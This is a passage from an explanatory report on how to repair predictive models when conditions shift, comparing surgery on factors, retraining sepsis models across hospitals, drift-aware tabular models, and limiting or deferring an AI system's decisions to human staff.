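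A method that searches for a stable subset of factors and drops the rest had an average error of 38.3, and in one test its error was twice that of ordinary regression. A method that guards only against changes of limited size had the lowest average error, 33.5. As in Nastl and Hardt's experiments, dropping useful factors often hurt predictions more than keeping unstable ones. Surgery makes most sense when a developer has good reason to expect a large change in a particular factor and cannot wait for new outcomes.

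### Retraining on local cases

A developer with outcomes from the new context doesn't have to name what changed, but must decide how to combine a few new cases with many old ones. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared ways of doing this on 216,536 intensive-care stays. The stays came from three collections: 29,698 from a Swiss hospital, 63,425 from an American one, and 123,413 from a group of American hospitals. Three types of neural network predicted sepsis six hours ahead from 48 repeated measurements and four fixed facts about the patient. The researchers moved models from Switzerland to each American collection and back, using five strategies:

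- Use the old model unchanged.
- Continue training the old model on local cases, updating either its final layers (fine-tuning) or all of its weights (retraining).
- Train a new model on local cases alone.
- Train on old and local cases together, with a penalty if the network represents the two hospitals' patients differently (domain adaptation).
- Train on old and local cases together without a penalty (pooling).

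The best strategy depended on the number of local stays.

| Local stays | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| None | The unchanged model is the only option |
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining all the weights, followed by pooling |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Domain adaptation |
| 32,000 or more | Pooling by AUC, local training by precision-recall |

The unchanged models had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.69, while networks trained on all the local data reached 0.70 to 0.77. For one type of network, local training needed about 12,000 stays to beat a borrowed model. The network trained on the group of American hospitals scored 0.689 in Switzerland. A Swiss network scored only 0.567 when trained on 5% of the local data, about 1,200 stays with some 76 cases of sepsis, and 0.699 when trained on about 12,000 stays.

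Fine-tuning did consistently worse than the leading strategies, although earlier studies of sepsis prediction had mostly relied on it. Tranchellini and colleagues did not test why. A likely reason is that the final layers receive only the earlier layers' output. If the earlier layers learned in America to discard a pattern that matters in Switzerland, new weights in the final layers can't recover it. But the researchers also gave the retrained networks stronger protection against memorizing their training cases, so the frozen layers may not explain the whole difference.

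This seems to conflict with the results of Zeng and colleagues, whose networks improved after further training on just 32 cases with the language model frozen. In their experiment, updating all of the small network's weights worked about as well as a technique that changes far fewer. Freezing the language model may have done less harm because it was trained on general text, not fitted to one state's records.

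The result for 32,000 or more local stays comes only from tests that moved a Swiss model to American hospitals, because the Swiss collection is too small to supply that many local stays. The Swiss model had trained on about 24,000 stays, fewer than the American hospitals had, so it could hardly have added much. A large hospital might benefit more from a model trained on a much larger network's data.

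Tranchellini and colleagues also measured only how the inputs differed, not how their relationship with sepsis differed. Between any two collections, at least 18 of the 48 measurements differed significantly in their averages, spread and extremes. Some of these differences may have come from the way hospitals record results. For one type of white blood cell, values ran from 0 to 100% in one collection and from 0 to 10% in the others. If laboratory reporting caused this difference, converting the values would be a better repair than training a network to compensate for it.

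### Models that expect drift

Retraining always lags, because the lender must wait for outcomes while conditions continue to change. If the right weight on income was 3.5 three years ago, 3 two years ago and 2.5 last year, a model that extrapolated the trend would use 2 this year. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, built a model to extrapolate such trends. They pretrained it on about 30 million artificial tables in which the strength of some causal links changes over time. The user gives it a real table with dates, and it predicts later cases without further training.

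The repair was tested on eight artificial and ten real datasets, always with training on earlier periods and testing on later ones. The table shows the AUC in the later periods.

| Method | Artificial data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| Best competing method | 0.749 | 0.820 |
| CatBoost, all earlier periods, no dates | 0.613 | 0.794 |
| CatBoost, most recent period only | 0.684 | 0.752 |

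The new model's large advantage on artificial data almost vanishes on real data, where the difference of 0.002 is well within the margin of error. Its probabilities were more reliable on the real data, with an average calibration error of 0.062 compared with 0.083 for the best competitor. Its accuracy was also somewhat higher, at 73.6% against 71.2%. Helli and colleagues suggest that the artificial datasets changed more strongly and that real changes are more complicated and therefore harder to project into the future.

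With CatBoost, discarding older cases and retraining on only the most recent period raised the AUC by 0.07 on the artificial data but lowered it by 0.04 on the real data. In the real data, the older cases helped more than their outdated patterns hurt. A lender that deletes its pre-pandemic loans from the training data may therefore lose more than it gains, unless conditions changed drastically.

The model handles only small to moderately sized tables, and no trend in the loans of 2017 to 2019 pointed to a lockdown. Helli and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Wild-Time, in which none of 13 other methods designed for change consistently beat ordinary training on later data. In *Beyond IID* (2026), newer pretrained models for tables still did comparatively badly on unfamiliar groups.

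### Limiting where a system may decide

An organization can also leave the model as it is and restrict its use. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, consider this for systems that help military commanders identify forces, plan supplies or choose a course of action. They argue that the more clearly an organization defines a system's scope, the more easily it can make sure the system works within it. A program that learns to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston, for instance, may not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. They advise testing systems under different operating conditions and telling users where each performs well or badly.

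They are especially wary of language-model products that offer everything from identifying enemy units to sending commands to a drone. Conversing with such a system encourages operators to treat it as a companion and to use it for tasks that nobody has tested it on.

A report on the same systems by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, turns this kind of advice into procedures. It recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context forces may use a system. Units would need regular certification and would share performance figures with specialists who can check whether use is still justified. A designated officer in each unit would record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

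Written conditions for stopping a system can refer to facts outside the factors the system uses, which gives them an advantage over detection methods that rely on its inputs. For example, a lender could have had a rule that automatic approvals stop whenever a regulator changes what firms report to credit files. In 2020, an employee who read the FCA's announcement could have applied that rule the same day, before any altered files arrived. Such a rule covers only the kinds of change that somebody thought of in advance. For other changes, somebody needs the authority to stop the system without a written rule.

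Probasco and colleagues support their advice on limiting the use of AI systems with reasoning and examples. A comparison of units that follow such limits with units that don't would be stronger evidence. The University of Michigan applied a limit of this kind when it switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, but the study that counted those alerts did not measure whether patients did better or worse without them.

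A less strict limit is to let the model decide only familiar cases and hand the rest to a person. Suppose the lender's model misjudges 5% of familiar applicants and 30% of unfamiliar ones, while a loan officer misjudges 20% of the unfamiliar ones. The table shows the overall error rate.

| | 10% of applicants unfamiliar | 40% of applicants unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 7.5% | 15% |
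| Officer decides all unfamiliar cases | 6.5% | 11% |
| Officer has time for only 10% of all applicants | 6.5% | 14% |

In an ordinary year, a loan officer with time to review a tenth of the applicants is enough. After a shock, the same officer can review only a quarter of the unfamiliar cases, and most of the benefit of the review disappears. If the lender makes the remaining applicants wait for the officer, a queue forms like the one that held up Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

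Handing over cases also helps only if the officer judges them more accurately than the model does, and the record of people overruling formulas gives little reason to assume this. Some of the most dangerous cases look familiar to the model. For example, it would approve the waiter whose restaurant has closed, and no one would see the application.

### Matching the repair to the failure

| Repair | Failures it can address | Cost | Strength of the evidence |
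|---|---|---|---|
| Add the factor or a proxy | An omitted factor, and weights that are stale because of it | Collecting the factor, and outcomes for cases in which it varies | Moderate: a very large test between states, but of embeddings and not of the missing factor itself |
| Remove unstable factors | A stale weight, or a factor that has changed meaning | Lower accuracy if nothing changes, and a correct diagram | Limited: sound theory, with mixed results on real data |
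| Retrain on new cases | A stale weight, a factor that has changed meaning, or an unused factor once it varies in the data | Waiting for outcomes, often from thousands of cases | Good for moves between hospitals, weak for sudden changes |
| Limit use | All four, if someone recognizes that the context has changed | Staff time, delays and decisions the system no longer makes | Weak: recommendations, examples and single cases |
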